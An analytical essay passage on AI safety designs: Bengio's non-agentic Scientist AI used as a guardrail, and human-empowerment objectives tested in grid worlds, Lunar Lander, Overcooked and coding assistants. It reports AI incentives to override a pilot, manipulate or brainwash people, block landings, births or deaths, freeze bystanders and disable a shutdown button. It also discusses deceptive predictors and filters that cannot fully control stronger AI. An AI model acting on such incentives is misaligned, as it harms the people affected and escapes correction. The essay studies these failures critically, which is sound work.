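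The argument also rests on the idealised assumptions that the agent has unlimited computing power and that the true environment is among the hypotheses it considers from the start. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge these assumptions, and they report no experiments.

They also warn about AI systems with apparently harmless goals, such as an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of curiosity. That warning would be reasonable even if the formula were wrong. If such a scientist needed a larger laboratory, it would have a reason to acquire one, possibly on land that people were using.

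### Understanding without acting

Exploration and power-seeking are dangerous because the AI acts on the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that understands the world without being an agent in it. It explains what people observe and answers their questions. One part, the world model, generates theories to explain the data. The other part uses those theories to work out how likely an answer is to be true, and reports its uncertainty.

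Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions open to a system), each of which can vary in degree. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but can't move, is as intelligent as before but has almost no affordances. Fornasiere and colleagues want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. They work at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to pursue this idea.

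A curious agent chooses actions that will show it something informative. Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI whose training objective wouldn't depend on anything it does in the world, so it wouldn't score higher by arranging to see more. It could still help plan research, because people could use its probabilities to calculate how informative an experiment was likely to be. If asked how hunger affects invention, it might calculate that starving half the population would yield 1 bit of information. People would refuse to run that experiment, but an agent that maximises information gain would have a reason to run it.

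Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may change how people vote, and a system could in principle learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. They also expect the Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing should bring it closer to those probabilities.

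A system like this would have no reason of its own to protect or harm people. It also wouldn't stop anyone else from building an agent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also propose using it as a guardrail. Before another AI acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a dilemma for this use. It proves that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt sent to an AI more powerful than the filter. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. But if they can build a trustworthy AI that intelligent at a similar cost, it isn't clear why anyone would still use the untrusted one. One possible reason is that people want AI to act as well as explain,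 and a predictor alone doesn't act.

Training also might not produce a system without goals. In July 2026 LawZero released a mathematical safety case addressing this risk, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. To deceive its users, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof shows that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, provided that these coordinated patterns are rare before training and that training doesn't directly encourage them. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, likewise argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. As with Turner and colleagues' count of goals, a small share is reassuring only if training doesn't favour the dangerous cases.

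Somebody could also turn the predictor back into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and telling it what happened. Bengio and colleagues treat this as misuse, to be handled with technical guardrails, security and law. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, place the Scientist AI within a larger set of protections, including limits on what agents can access and independent checks on what they do.

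Bengio now wants to build an agent on top of the predictor. He told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could be used to train an agent with similar guarantees of honesty. Designers would still have to choose the honest agent's goal, whether knowledge, human empowerment or something else.

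## Does giving people more options give them what they want?

Researchers have built assistants with human empowerment as part or all of their goal, and have tested some of them with real people. These assistants are designed to give a person more options, without information about which option the person wants. Most of them helped. But in the best-known experiment, when the designers put too much weight on empowerment, the assistant prevented a pilot from landing a spacecraft by keeping it in the air.

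### Moving blocks for a stranger

One way to help a stranger is to guess what they want, and another is to clear away obstacles in general. *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared these approaches in a small grid world. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who always headed straight for a goal. The assistant could slide the blocks into neighbouring free squares. It saw the person and the blocks but not the goal.

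One assistant guessed the goal from the person's movements. Another estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures, counting the different arrangements of person and blocks at the end, and taking the logarithm. In one set of 100 trials, the person started in the middle of the grid with a block on every side:

| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps, when successful |
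|---|---|---|
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Guessed between two squares, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guessed between two squares, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guessed among all the squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that guessed the person's goal failed when it moved a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed until time ran out. An assistant that maximises empowerment doesn't rely on guessing the goal, but it took nearly twice as many steps as an assistant that guessed well.

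Du and colleagues also preferred empowerment for a reason that is harder to measure. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path or carry the person to the other end. Either way the person gets there, but someone being carried no longer controls their own movement.

### The copilot that wouldn't land

In the video game Lunar Lander, a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find this extremely difficult. Du and colleagues trained a copilot that shared the controls and could override the player when it rated the player's action much worse than the best one available.

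Counting outcomes is pointless when a craft can be anywhere on the screen, so they used a cruder estimate. From each state, a program ran ten random flights and measured how widely the final positions varied. They added this to the copilot's ordinary reward:

reward = task reward + c × estimated empowerment

The task reward was for landing at the right site. The copilot couldn't see where that was and could infer it only from the player's last 20 actions.

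Twenty people played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one trained on the task reward alone, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the reward-only copilot. A simulated pilot that took the wrong action three times in ten landed 12% of the time alone, 9% with the reward-only copilot and 31% with the empowerment copilot.

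The empowerment copilot steadied and slowed the craft, but players had less sideways control. They agreed more strongly that it made parts of the game easier. They also rated their control over the craft higher, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. They leaned slightly towards agreeing that the copilot often overrode useful controls, with an average rating of 4.5. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that empowerment helped people land than that it made them feel in control.

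These results came from setting c to 0.001, the best of the values Du and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 10. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and just hover. A craft in the air can still go almost anywhere, but landing uses up its options.

### A bad setting or a bad goal?

Cannell, who proposes human empowerment as the main goal for very capable AI, blames the hovering on a badly set parameter. He notes that the copilot worked at the right setting and that nearly every machine learning system fails at some settings. He also thinks the game is too short to test his claim that the best plan for gaining power approaches the best plan for almost any other goal. In his view, hovering is best only for an AI that looks a few moments ahead. If the craft had limited fuel, a crash were fatal and the astronaut could live for years after landing, the most empowering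 plan would be to land safely.

A commenter under Cannell's post argues that if human empowerment were safe to maximise, giving it more weight shouldn't have made the copilot worse. The copilot got worse because the pilot wanted to land, and landing gives up options.

Part of the failure probably comes from the crude estimate, which measured how far the craft could travel without accounting for whether the pilot decided where it went. A copilot that ignored the pilot completely could keep the estimate high even though the pilot's real empowerment was zero.

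A correct measure would remove the reason to ignore the pilot, but it could leave a reason to prevent the landing. Suppose that a pilot in the air can reach 31 places in the air or can land. That makes 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. After landing, the pilot has one outcome and 0 bits. Left alone, the pilot will land after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the copilot's choices are worth:

| What the copilot does | Pilot's total empowerment |
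|---|---|
| Lets the pilot land | 48 bits |
| Lets the pilot fly anywhere but blocks the landing | 495 bits |
| Talks the pilot out of wanting to land | 500 bits |

Blocking the landing removes one of 32 outcomes and lowers the pilot's empowerment by less than a twentieth of a bit per step, whereas allowing it lowers empowerment by 5 bits at every step afterward. Heitzig and Potham's robot disabled its destroy button for much the same reason.

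In Cannell's longer story, the copilot lands at once if life after landing offers the astronaut more than 5 bits. But if it offers 3 bits and the craft has fuel for 100 steps, landing immediately is worth 300 bits, while hovering until the tank is almost empty and then landing is worth about 427. So Cannell is right that a far-sighted copilot would land eventually, but it would choose the time and place that left the most options, which may not be the ones the astronaut wanted.

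In the actual experiment, the designers knew that Lunar Lander players want to land, so they built that goal into the copilot's task reward. Adding empowerment made the craft easier to fly. This is good evidence for adding a little empowerment to a known task, but Cannell proposes using empowerment when the AI doesn't know the task.

### When looking further ahead helps

Other experiments made increasing options the helper's only goal, or nearly so. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the options of another simulated agent, the leader. They measured options in three ways: the number of states the leader could reach in n steps, the entropy of where it would be after n steps, and the entropy of its next move. A helper could learn all three by watching, whereas Du and colleagues'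 method needed a simulator.

In one grid world, the leader wanted an apple on the far side of a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In another, the apple was at the closed end of a corridor, and the helper only had to keep out of the way. The helper could see whether the apple had been eaten but didn't know that the leader wanted it.

Helpers that looked 12 steps ahead and gave enough weight to the future held the door open and kept clear of the corridor. A helper that looked only one step ahead, and whose objective included the leader's future options, stood in the corridor's entrance and shut the leader out. A leader moving at random in the open has five possible moves, counting standing still, or 2.32 bits. In a corridor it has three, or 1.58 bits. Blocking the entrance kept the leader where it had more moves, but also kept it from the apple in the corridor.

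Franzmeyer and colleagues tested Du and colleagues' method on the same grids with every horizon from 1 to 12. The helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and kept the corridor clear at horizons of 1 and 2, so it did both only at 2. They suspect that the method's estimate included some of the helper's own empowerment.

Cannell regards this work as an early version of his own proposal, and the corridor does support him on one point, since looking further ahead fixed the failure. This worked because the leader can walk back out of the corridor. Twelve steps cover the whole grid, so a leader that enters the dead end loses nothing in the long run. A landing that ends the game is different, because no horizon is long enough to bring the pilot's options back. Looking further ahead therefore helps an assistant tolerate people's reversible choices much more than their irreversible ones.

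The helpers also did well in harder tests. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's options was about as useful as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded a slow leader from its pursuers. They did better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, probably because captures are rare whereas options change at every step. These helpers also had a small penalty for leaving the playing area. In a test without movement, a helper shared out three kinds of resource between two consumers with different tastes. When it shared them at random, 34% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed. When it was trained on the various measures of choice, 7% to 8% failed, about the same as when it was trained on the consumers' own rewards.

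Franzmeyer and colleagues used the simplest measure, the entropy of the leader's next move, for the apples and the game of tag. It is easy to compute, but it can't distinguish a leader with many good routes from an undecided one. A leader walking straight towards the only apple it is trying to reach scores low.

### Kitchens and code

Du and colleagues' estimate also fails in more complicated worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested it in the same kind of grid with more blocks. An assistant using the estimate did well with two blocks, but in the more crowded grids, which had up to ten, it did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

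The paper's own method uses effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. For each action, it estimates

log₂ [ P(future | state, person's action) ÷ P(future | state) ]

If a person's action makes a certain future four times as likely, that counts as 2 bits. Neural networks learn these ratios by training on recorded histories to pick out the future that followed a given action from a batch of others. The assistant that uses these ratios performed as well as the older one with two blocks, though it learned more slowly, and did much better with more blocks.

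It also worked in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "person" was a program trained to imitate human players. The average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
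| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Random moves scored well, which suggests that the simulated cook could do much of the work alone, and that a helper acting on a wrong idea can be worse than one moving at random. In one episode, the empowerment assistant waited until the cook had put an onion into an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the cook's action. Finishing the fuller pot might have produced a meal sooner, but it would have had less to do with what the cook had just chosen.

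By 2025 researchers were applying the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* criticizes programming assistants for often writing a large block of code based on one wrong assumption, which the user then has to find. It proposes training the assistant to write what the user would predictably have written and then stop.

The link to empowerment is an inequality. How much the user's next piece of text can influence the future is at most the uncertainty about what that piece will be:

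I(next text; future) ≤ H(next text)

If a language model can already predict the text, the user has little influence by typing it, so the assistant may as well type it. In training, the assistant learns to offer the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a probability above 2^(−η). In the simulations, η was 0.32, which puts the threshold at about 80%.

In those simulations, another language model played the programmer and worked through 554 competition problems. On average, its success rate nearly tripled compared with its results alongside a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. Then 18 people tried the assistant against an untrained version of the same small model, which could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Neither they nor the researcher running the session knew which was which:

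| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People clearly preferred an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner. They accepted a larger share of its suggestions, though fewer in total (about 17 each, compared with 21). The study compared preferences and editing, so it doesn't show that anyone solved more problems.

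Predictability is also only a rough guide to which decisions matter. The inequality sets an upper limit on influence, so text that is hard to predict, such as a variable name, may still have almost none. A predictable choice can also matter a great deal to a user who wanted the unusual one. At a threshold of 80%, an assistant may be wrong one time in five about what the user was going to write. The study with people used η = 4 because participants in a pilot study had liked that setting, which let a suggestion continue until its estimated probability had fallen to about 6%.

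The user is protected here mostly by the way the work is arranged, since they can reject any suggestion and declare the program finished at any time. Unlike the Lunar Lander copilot, which could override its pilot, this assistant can't override anybody.

All four experiments also took place in worlds where options and wants mostly coincide. In a grid, nearly every place an assistant can open up is somewhere the person might want to go. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* argues that ordinary life is different. People care whether a room is clean, but not about the position of every speck of dust. When people can control far more things than they care about, an assistant that maximises empowerment may give them control over the dust rather than over what matters to them, as with the board of useless toggles.

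### Saving and never spending

Even when people care about every option they have, they want to use some of them. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, objected that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would oppose his doing anything with that power, because he might use it up. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, likewise worried that the AI would want him to accumulate resources and not spend them.

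Suppose a person's savings grow by 5% a year, and the number of things they could buy grows in proportion. The savings double about every 14 years, and each doubling adds 1 bit to the person's empowerment. Waiting one more year therefore adds 0.07 bits, while spending everything reduces this part of their empowerment to zero. Since this is true every year, maximizing empowerment would mean never spending the money.

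Cannell agrees that planning for the long term favours saving, but he thinks most apparent spending is an exchange of one kind of empowerment for another. Dinner with friends turns money into social connections, and a trip in a submarine turns it into knowledge and a good story. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a true loss. To handle such cases, he would have the AI learn people's short-term wants separately. He would also consider making the AI discount the future as people do, although too much discounting would break the convergence his argument needs.

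The point about exchange is true of many purchases, but it doesn't explain why people make them. Most people have friends to dinner because they enjoy it, and would still do so if it brought them no influence. An AI that approved of the dinner because it brought influence would stop approving once something else brought more.

Dividing the work between short-term wants and long-term empowerment is more promising, but another commenter pointed out that nobody knows where to draw the line. An AI that looks only a little way ahead behaves like the helper in the corridor, and one that looks very far ahead hoards. Moving the line doesn't settle the savings example either, because spending is a short-term want every year. The person gets to enjoy the money only if short-term wants sometimes outweigh long-term empowerment, and the AI can't decide when they should without knowing how much people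 value each. Empowerment was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The reply therefore works as a sketch of a mixed goal, which amounts to a concession that empowerment isn't enough by itself.

### Children, promises and protests

People also knowingly make choices that close off others. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then go to far fewer places on holiday. People would not want an assistant that hinders them from having children.

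An AI's incentive to talk people out of having a child could be large. Suppose the child would halve the number of things its parents could do each year for twenty years. They would lose 1 bit of empowerment a year, or about 18 bits in total at a discount factor of 0.99. An AI that counted only the parents' empowerment would therefore have reason to discourage them, unless the child later brought them enough new options to make up the loss. An AI that also counted the child's empowerment might encourage them instead, but neither AI would base its choice on what the parents wanted.

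Cannell's reply about exchange works best for another kind of commitment, in which people give up some freedom now and have more of it later. For example, people can't get a mortgage without making a binding promise to repay it, but the mortgage lets them buy a house, so a far-sighted AI would help them take out the mortgage. Many promises, partnerships and qualifications work the same way.

The link between having more options and getting what you want is much weaker for people like the environmentalists in one commenter's example, who volunteer to be tied to a tree. They give up their freedom of movement to protect the tree. They might gain allies and influence from the protest, in which case an AI that maximised their empowerment would help them. If they stood to gain nothing, it would try to keep them at home. Either way, the AI would judge the protest by its effect on the protesters'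 power, which is not why they are protesting.

### A considered wish to die

The objection is most serious when someone decides, after long reflection, that they no longer want to live. A commenter, JenniferRM, imagined reaching this decision after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Death permanently reduces a person's empowerment to zero, so an AI with the sole goal of empowering that person would always oppose it.

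Cannell agrees that it would, but suggests the person might by then be so powerful that the AI's wishes no longer mattered. He also suggests an AI serving all of humanity could accept some suicides, because they would hardly lower the total. The second suggestion isn't reassuring, since the total would fall just as little if the people who died had wanted to live.

But Cannell's main reply is that the AI would be right to object. He imagines Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray hits his brain and causes a benign tumour. Bob would have wanted protection from this beforehand, and would probably accept a cure afterwards. Cannell believes that suicidal thinking comes from suffering, and that nearly everyone would choose to end the suffering and go on living if they could.

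This is convincing for people in Bob's position, and it is a good reason for an AI to offer them treatment and time. However, the argument depends on what Bob wants, or would want if he were well. The empowerment formula doesn't include his wants, so the result would be the same if he had considered the cure and refused it. JenniferRM's example also leaves out the illness and the suffering, and some people who are dying in pain have no cure available. Another commenter noted that several countries allow euthanasia, and thought it was the right choice in some situations.

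Cannell also argues that most people would prefer others not to end their own lives, and that in the long run even weak preferences like this would prevail if enough people held them. Other people would then decide whether someone could end their own life.

Here, keeping people alive conflicts with respecting their choices. An AI that never let anyone die would preserve the people now alive as well as possible, but it would take from some of them the deeply personal decision of whether to go on living. The landing and the child are milder cases of the same conflict, because the pilot and the parents survive whatever the AI does and only their decision is at stake. Human empowerment measures the choices people have and assigns no value to the act of choosing.

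JenniferRM's remedy is for the AI to offer help but never act on people without their permission. This rule would let the pilot land and the couple have their child. It would have to be added to the AI separately, because the goal's formula includes nothing about permission. An AI that followed the rule could still try to influence what people agreed to.

### Making people want power

In the pilot example, the copilot did best by talking the pilot out of wanting to land. It could then leave landing available as an option, because the pilot would never choose it.

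Steiner considers this the central problem. He compares the way a person's values change over a lifetime to water running downhill. Different streams can end in different ponds, but an AI that rewarded power alone would send them all to the same ocean. A kind person, a sadist and a machine that wanted only paperclips would all end up wanting only power. Byrnes compares two ways an AI could spend Monday. It could gather resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, which would be good. Or it could brainwash the person to be hungrier for power, which would also make them better at getting resources from Tuesday onwards. He doesn't see how the formula could distinguish the good case from the bad one.

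Cannell has several replies:

- The AI has no reason to change what people ultimately want, because power is useful for nearly any long-term goal.
- A superhuman AI could produce wealth far more efficiently than a brainwashed person could.
- To empower *you*, the AI has to keep you recognisably the same person.
- An AI that truly wanted to empower you would also give you power over the AI itself.

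The first reply fails for any goal that eventually requires people to give something up. The pilot's goal was to land, for example, and the copilot's score went up when the pilot gave up on landing. The reply about wealth is probably correct but misses the difficulty, which is that the AI needs people to spend less rather than earn more.

Requiring the AI to preserve people's identities offers some protection, depending on what counts as the same person. If identity consists of memories and a body, the AI can change people's values without breaking the rule, but if it also includes their values, the AI needs to know what those are. Steiner adds that such a rule only limits the AI's search, and the AI would still look for the most power-hungry person who would count as you.

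Power over the AI would protect people best if they had it early enough and could use it to say no. But the AI would decide when to hand over that power, and before doing so it would have a reason to make sure people wouldn't use it to give up their options.

Cannell expects that the AI would have some influence on people. An easy early step would be to use "clever words" to steer them towards greater empowerment. Later, the AI would aim to change some aspects of their minds, perhaps including how much they care about the distant future. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, and that competition would push future societies in the same direction anyway. Byrnes answers that the values most at odds with empowerment are also the ones that determine what the future is for. If people lost those values, it would be little comfort that competition would have removed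 them anyway.

An AI that maximised effective empowerment would have a more direct reason to change people, because that measure depends on what they do. Someone who spends every evening the same way adds nothing to the score on those evenings. If the AI persuaded them to choose evenly among eight activities with different results, each evening would add 3 bits, even if they preferred the old routine.

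### Checking whether people get what they wanted

Guessing people's goals and expanding their options fail in different situations, so Du and colleagues suggest combining them. In their grid world, the assistant that had put a block on the goal could have switched briefly to empowerment, which would have moved the block away. A commenter on Cannell's post considered the reverse, an AI that would normally expand a person's options but switch to helping with their plan once it noticed that they meant to commit to one. The copilot would steady the craft until the pilot began to descend, then help with the landing. The commenter expected this design to have many problems. The AI would still have to infer what people want in order to notice a commitment, and it could infer wrongly.

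Whatever the design, people could check the results directly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proposes a test that uses records of how people fare with an assistant. It compares p, how often they get the thing they were trying to get, with q, how often they would get it by chance:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

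Suppose there are four equally likely goals, and each session achieves exactly one of them. If people get the one they want 90% of the time, the score is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If they get it 25% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, the score is 0, no matter how many other things they could have done. A copilot that never let anybody land at any of four sites would also score 0.

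A machine that always delivered one of the three wrong goals would still score 0.42 bits, so anyone using the test also has to check that p is larger than q. They also have to find out what each person was trying to do, which may mean asking them. The paper recommends the test only for monitoring, because an assistant rewarded for its score would have a reason to distort it.

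## Whose power counts, and who is counted?

The Lunar Lander copilot had one pilot to help, and no one else was present. Most assistants will work among people they don't serve. Yang and colleagues call these people bystanders and tested what happens to them when an assistant helps someone else.

### What a bystander can lose

They measure the loss by comparing two assistants in the same world. One is the assistant they have trained. The other is a reference, such as an assistant that acts at random. If J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps discounted, the loss is

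D = J(with the reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a bystander who has 2 bits of empowerment at every step under the reference and 1.5 bits under the trained assistant loses a total of 50 bits.

Some older measures of an AI's side effects track which states of the world remain reachable, so they can miss a loss of control. Suppose a woman used to walk to the canteen whenever she liked, and now gets there only when a robot happens to push her that way. The canteen is still reachable, but she no longer decides when she eats. Her effective empowerment falls because it depends on how much her own actions affect the outcome.

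Whether a bystander appears to be harmed also depends on the baseline. An assistant that acts at random pushes things around too, so a bystander may be better off with the trained assistant than with the random one but still worse off than with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. They define a tradeoff as an action that, compared with the reference, raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ bits. Let η be how many more tradeoffs the trained assistant makes than the reference would, with later ones discounted. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. The bystander loses overall if

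ηδ > ε

For example, if ten extra tradeoffs each make the bystander lose at least half a bit, and the bystander gains at most 3 bits from everything else, the net loss is at least 2 bits. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, since a bystander whose losses exceed their gains ends up worse off. It doesn't show how often a real assistant would make such tradeoffs.

### Four hundred small worlds

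To find out, they built grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that get in people's way. The two simulated people plan a path to their own goals, and each gets a new goal after reaching the last. The assistant had one of four levels of ability:

- It could push a box next to it.
- It could push or pull a box next to it.
- It had no body and could move any box on the grid by one square.
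- It could move any box and also freeze the bystander for four steps.

A program generated 100 layouts for each level. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the level. Assistants that knew the user's goal and tried to help the user reach it disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96%. Neither objective gave the assistant a reason to harm the bystander or to avoid doing so.

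On this evidence, empowerment is the less harmful of the two objectives for bystanders, though it still harmed them in at least a quarter of the layouts. The percentages show how often bystanders lost control, but not how much they lost. They also depend on how the program made the layouts. It started the user in a spot with few exits, put boxes beside them, and kept the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route. Moving boxes could therefore help the user a lot and block a path that had been clear for the bystander. The rate might be much higher or lower in an office or a hospital.

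The two objectives produced different results when the assistant could freeze the bystander, probably because they reward freezing in different situations. Two people can't pass each other in a narrow hallway, so a moving bystander could delay the user anywhere on the way to the goal. An assistant whose objective is to have the user arrive sooner may therefore gain from stopping the bystander early. Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment over only three steps, so freezing a bystander on the far side of the grid doesn't change the user's empowerment score. Freezing a bystander who is in the user's way can lower the score, because the bystander stays there.

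That doesn't make an empowerment objective safe. In one hand-designed layout, an assistant with this objective used the freeze more and more as training went on. As it did, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

Most of the other harm came from boxes in narrow places. In another hand-built layout, the assistant freed the user from a corner by pushing a box to the right, which shut the bystander in a hallway. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside instead. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective did not reward that. An assistant that could only push helped the user less and disempowered the bystander about as much, so weakening the assistant did not reliably reduce the harm.

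Yang and colleagues then tested 110 combinations of positions for the goal and a key needed to enter it, in a grid with a hallway. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block the hallway with the box. The harm therefore depended mainly on the shape of the space and seldom on where the two people wanted to go.

These worlds are very simple. The bystander follows a fixed script and can't complain, negotiate or learn to keep away from the assistant. The estimate of empowerment is also cruder than the definition. It simulates one chosen action and then random moves by everybody, including the assistant, so it measures how the walls and boxes limit a person at that moment and largely leaves out what the assistant is about to do. An assistant that always blocked the bystander at the last second could look harmless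 until then.

There was also only one assistant. If everybody had one, each person would be a bystander to everyone else's. Somebody who gained 1 bit from their own assistant and lost 0.01 bits to each of 200 neighbours' assistants would be 1 bit worse off than if nobody had one.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is *joint empowerment*, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals than with an assistant that served only the user, but the user reached fewer.

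In the layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both the user and the other person did better with the joint assistant than with one that acted at random. But the user gave up the extra benefit of an assistant that ignored everyone else. Yang and colleagues suggest that a joint assistant may be better aligned with the values of society as a whole, and leave open whether the trade-off is desirable. A buyer choosing between the two assistants at the same price has a reason to pick the one that works only for them.

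Adding up bits also allows one person's gain to outweigh another's total loss. If the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, a joint assistant would reduce the bystander to 0 if that raised the user to 4. A robot that maximised Heitzig and Potham's aggregate power, P, would refuse, because P gives the most weight to the least powerful.

A joint assistant must also know who the bystanders are and what each can do. That is easy on a grid with one bystander, but in a city somebody would have to decide whose empowerment goes into the sum. The same is true of any measure meant to cover humanity. As *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues, designers need principles for deciding whose interests count.

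### When somebody dies

Heitzig and Potham's formula for P has a term for each person in a fixed population. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they expect very large settings to raise problems of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, but they leave these problems open. They don't work out how P changes when people die or are born, though this is easy to do with small numbers.

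Take two people, one with 3 bits of power and one with 0, and set the inequality parameter ξ to 1, as they did in 2025:

P = −log₂(2⁻³ + 2⁰) = −log₂(1.125) = −0.17

If the second person dies, the result depends on whether the dead stay in the sum:

| What happens | P if the dead drop out | P if the dead stay in at 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both live, with 3 bits and 0 bits | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| The weaker person rises to 3 bits | 2 | 2 |
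| The weaker person dies | 3 | −0.17 |
| The stronger person dies | 0 | −1 |
| Both die | infinite | −1 |

If the dead are left out of the sum, the robot raises P most, short of killing both people, by letting the weaker one die, which gives a P of 3. Raising that person to 3 bits gives a P of only 2, and even a million bits would leave it just short of 3. This happens because P rises as the total shortage of power falls, and a person who isn't counted adds nothing to that total, just like a person with unlimited power. If everyone is dead, no shortage remains, so P is infinite.

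The same thing happens over time, because long-term power, L, adds a term for every future step and each extra term lowers the score. For one person who always has 3 bits, with the robot's discount factor at 0.9 and the other parameters at 1, L is −0.32 if life goes on indefinitely and 3 if the world ends after the present step. A robot whose model treated extinction as the end of the calculation would therefore have a reason to cause it. Designers can prevent this by treating extinction as a state that lasts forever, as Heitzig and Potham do with the destroyed robot in their two-button example.

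Keeping the dead in the sum at 0 bits gives much better incentives. In the 2026 version of the theory, a person's power can't fall below 0, so death gives them the lowest possible score, the same as permanent powerlessness. A robot with this rule would work hard to keep people alive as long as they had some power or might regain it, but would gain nothing by keeping anyone else alive.

Designers would probably have to set a dead person's score to 0 by hand, because goal-attainment capability is just as high when a goal comes true without the person doing anything. If two of a dead person's possible goals already hold, the formula gives a score of log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

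The number of dead people in the sum also grows over time. Suppose the robot can either raise the weaker person to 3 bits or leave things as they are, and nothing after the next step matters. At β = 5, the setting from the 2025 simulation, it helps more than 99.9% of the time. With 100 dead people in the sum at 0 bits each, it helps only about 51% of the time, because their terms make the difference between the two choices small relative to the total. Leaving out everyone who died before the robot was built would only postpone the problem.

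### When somebody is born

A birth lowers P because it adds another term. Two people with 3 bits each have a P of 2. If they have a child who also has 3 bits, P falls to 1.42, even though the parents have lost no power. Doubling a population without changing anyone's power lowers P by exactly 1 bit. A robot that maximised P would therefore have a reason to discourage births, unless children increased other people's power enough to offset the drop.

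Designers could reverse this by including people who might be born in the sum, at 0 bits each until they are born. A birth then raises P if the child has some power and others don't lose too much. For example, a couple with 3 bits each and one possible child have a P of −0.32. If the child is born with only 0.1 bits and each parent falls to 2.8 bits, P still rises to −0.29. With enough possible people, the robot would favour an enormous population in which each person has hardly any power.

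This result closely resembles the Repugnant Conclusion in philosophy, which says that for any population of very happy people, there is a better, much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) discusses Eckersley's argument that theorems in population ethics limit what an AI's objective can achieve. According to these theorems, no way of ranking populations can satisfy every condition that seems obviously right. The theorems concern wellbeing, but P, which concerns power, also requires comparing populations of different sizes.

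Dividing the sum by the number of living people before taking the logarithm doesn't solve the problem either. The two people with 3 bits and 0 bits then score 0.83, and the score still rises to 3 if the weaker one dies. Averaging does seem to be an improvement in one respect, because adding a child with the same power as everyone else no longer changes the score.

A designer might instead forbid the robot to cause deaths or interfere with births, and use P only to compare futures that contain the same people. This would remove the worst incentives but leave the robot without guidance in many ordinary decisions, because a new road or a vaccine changes who is born and who dies.

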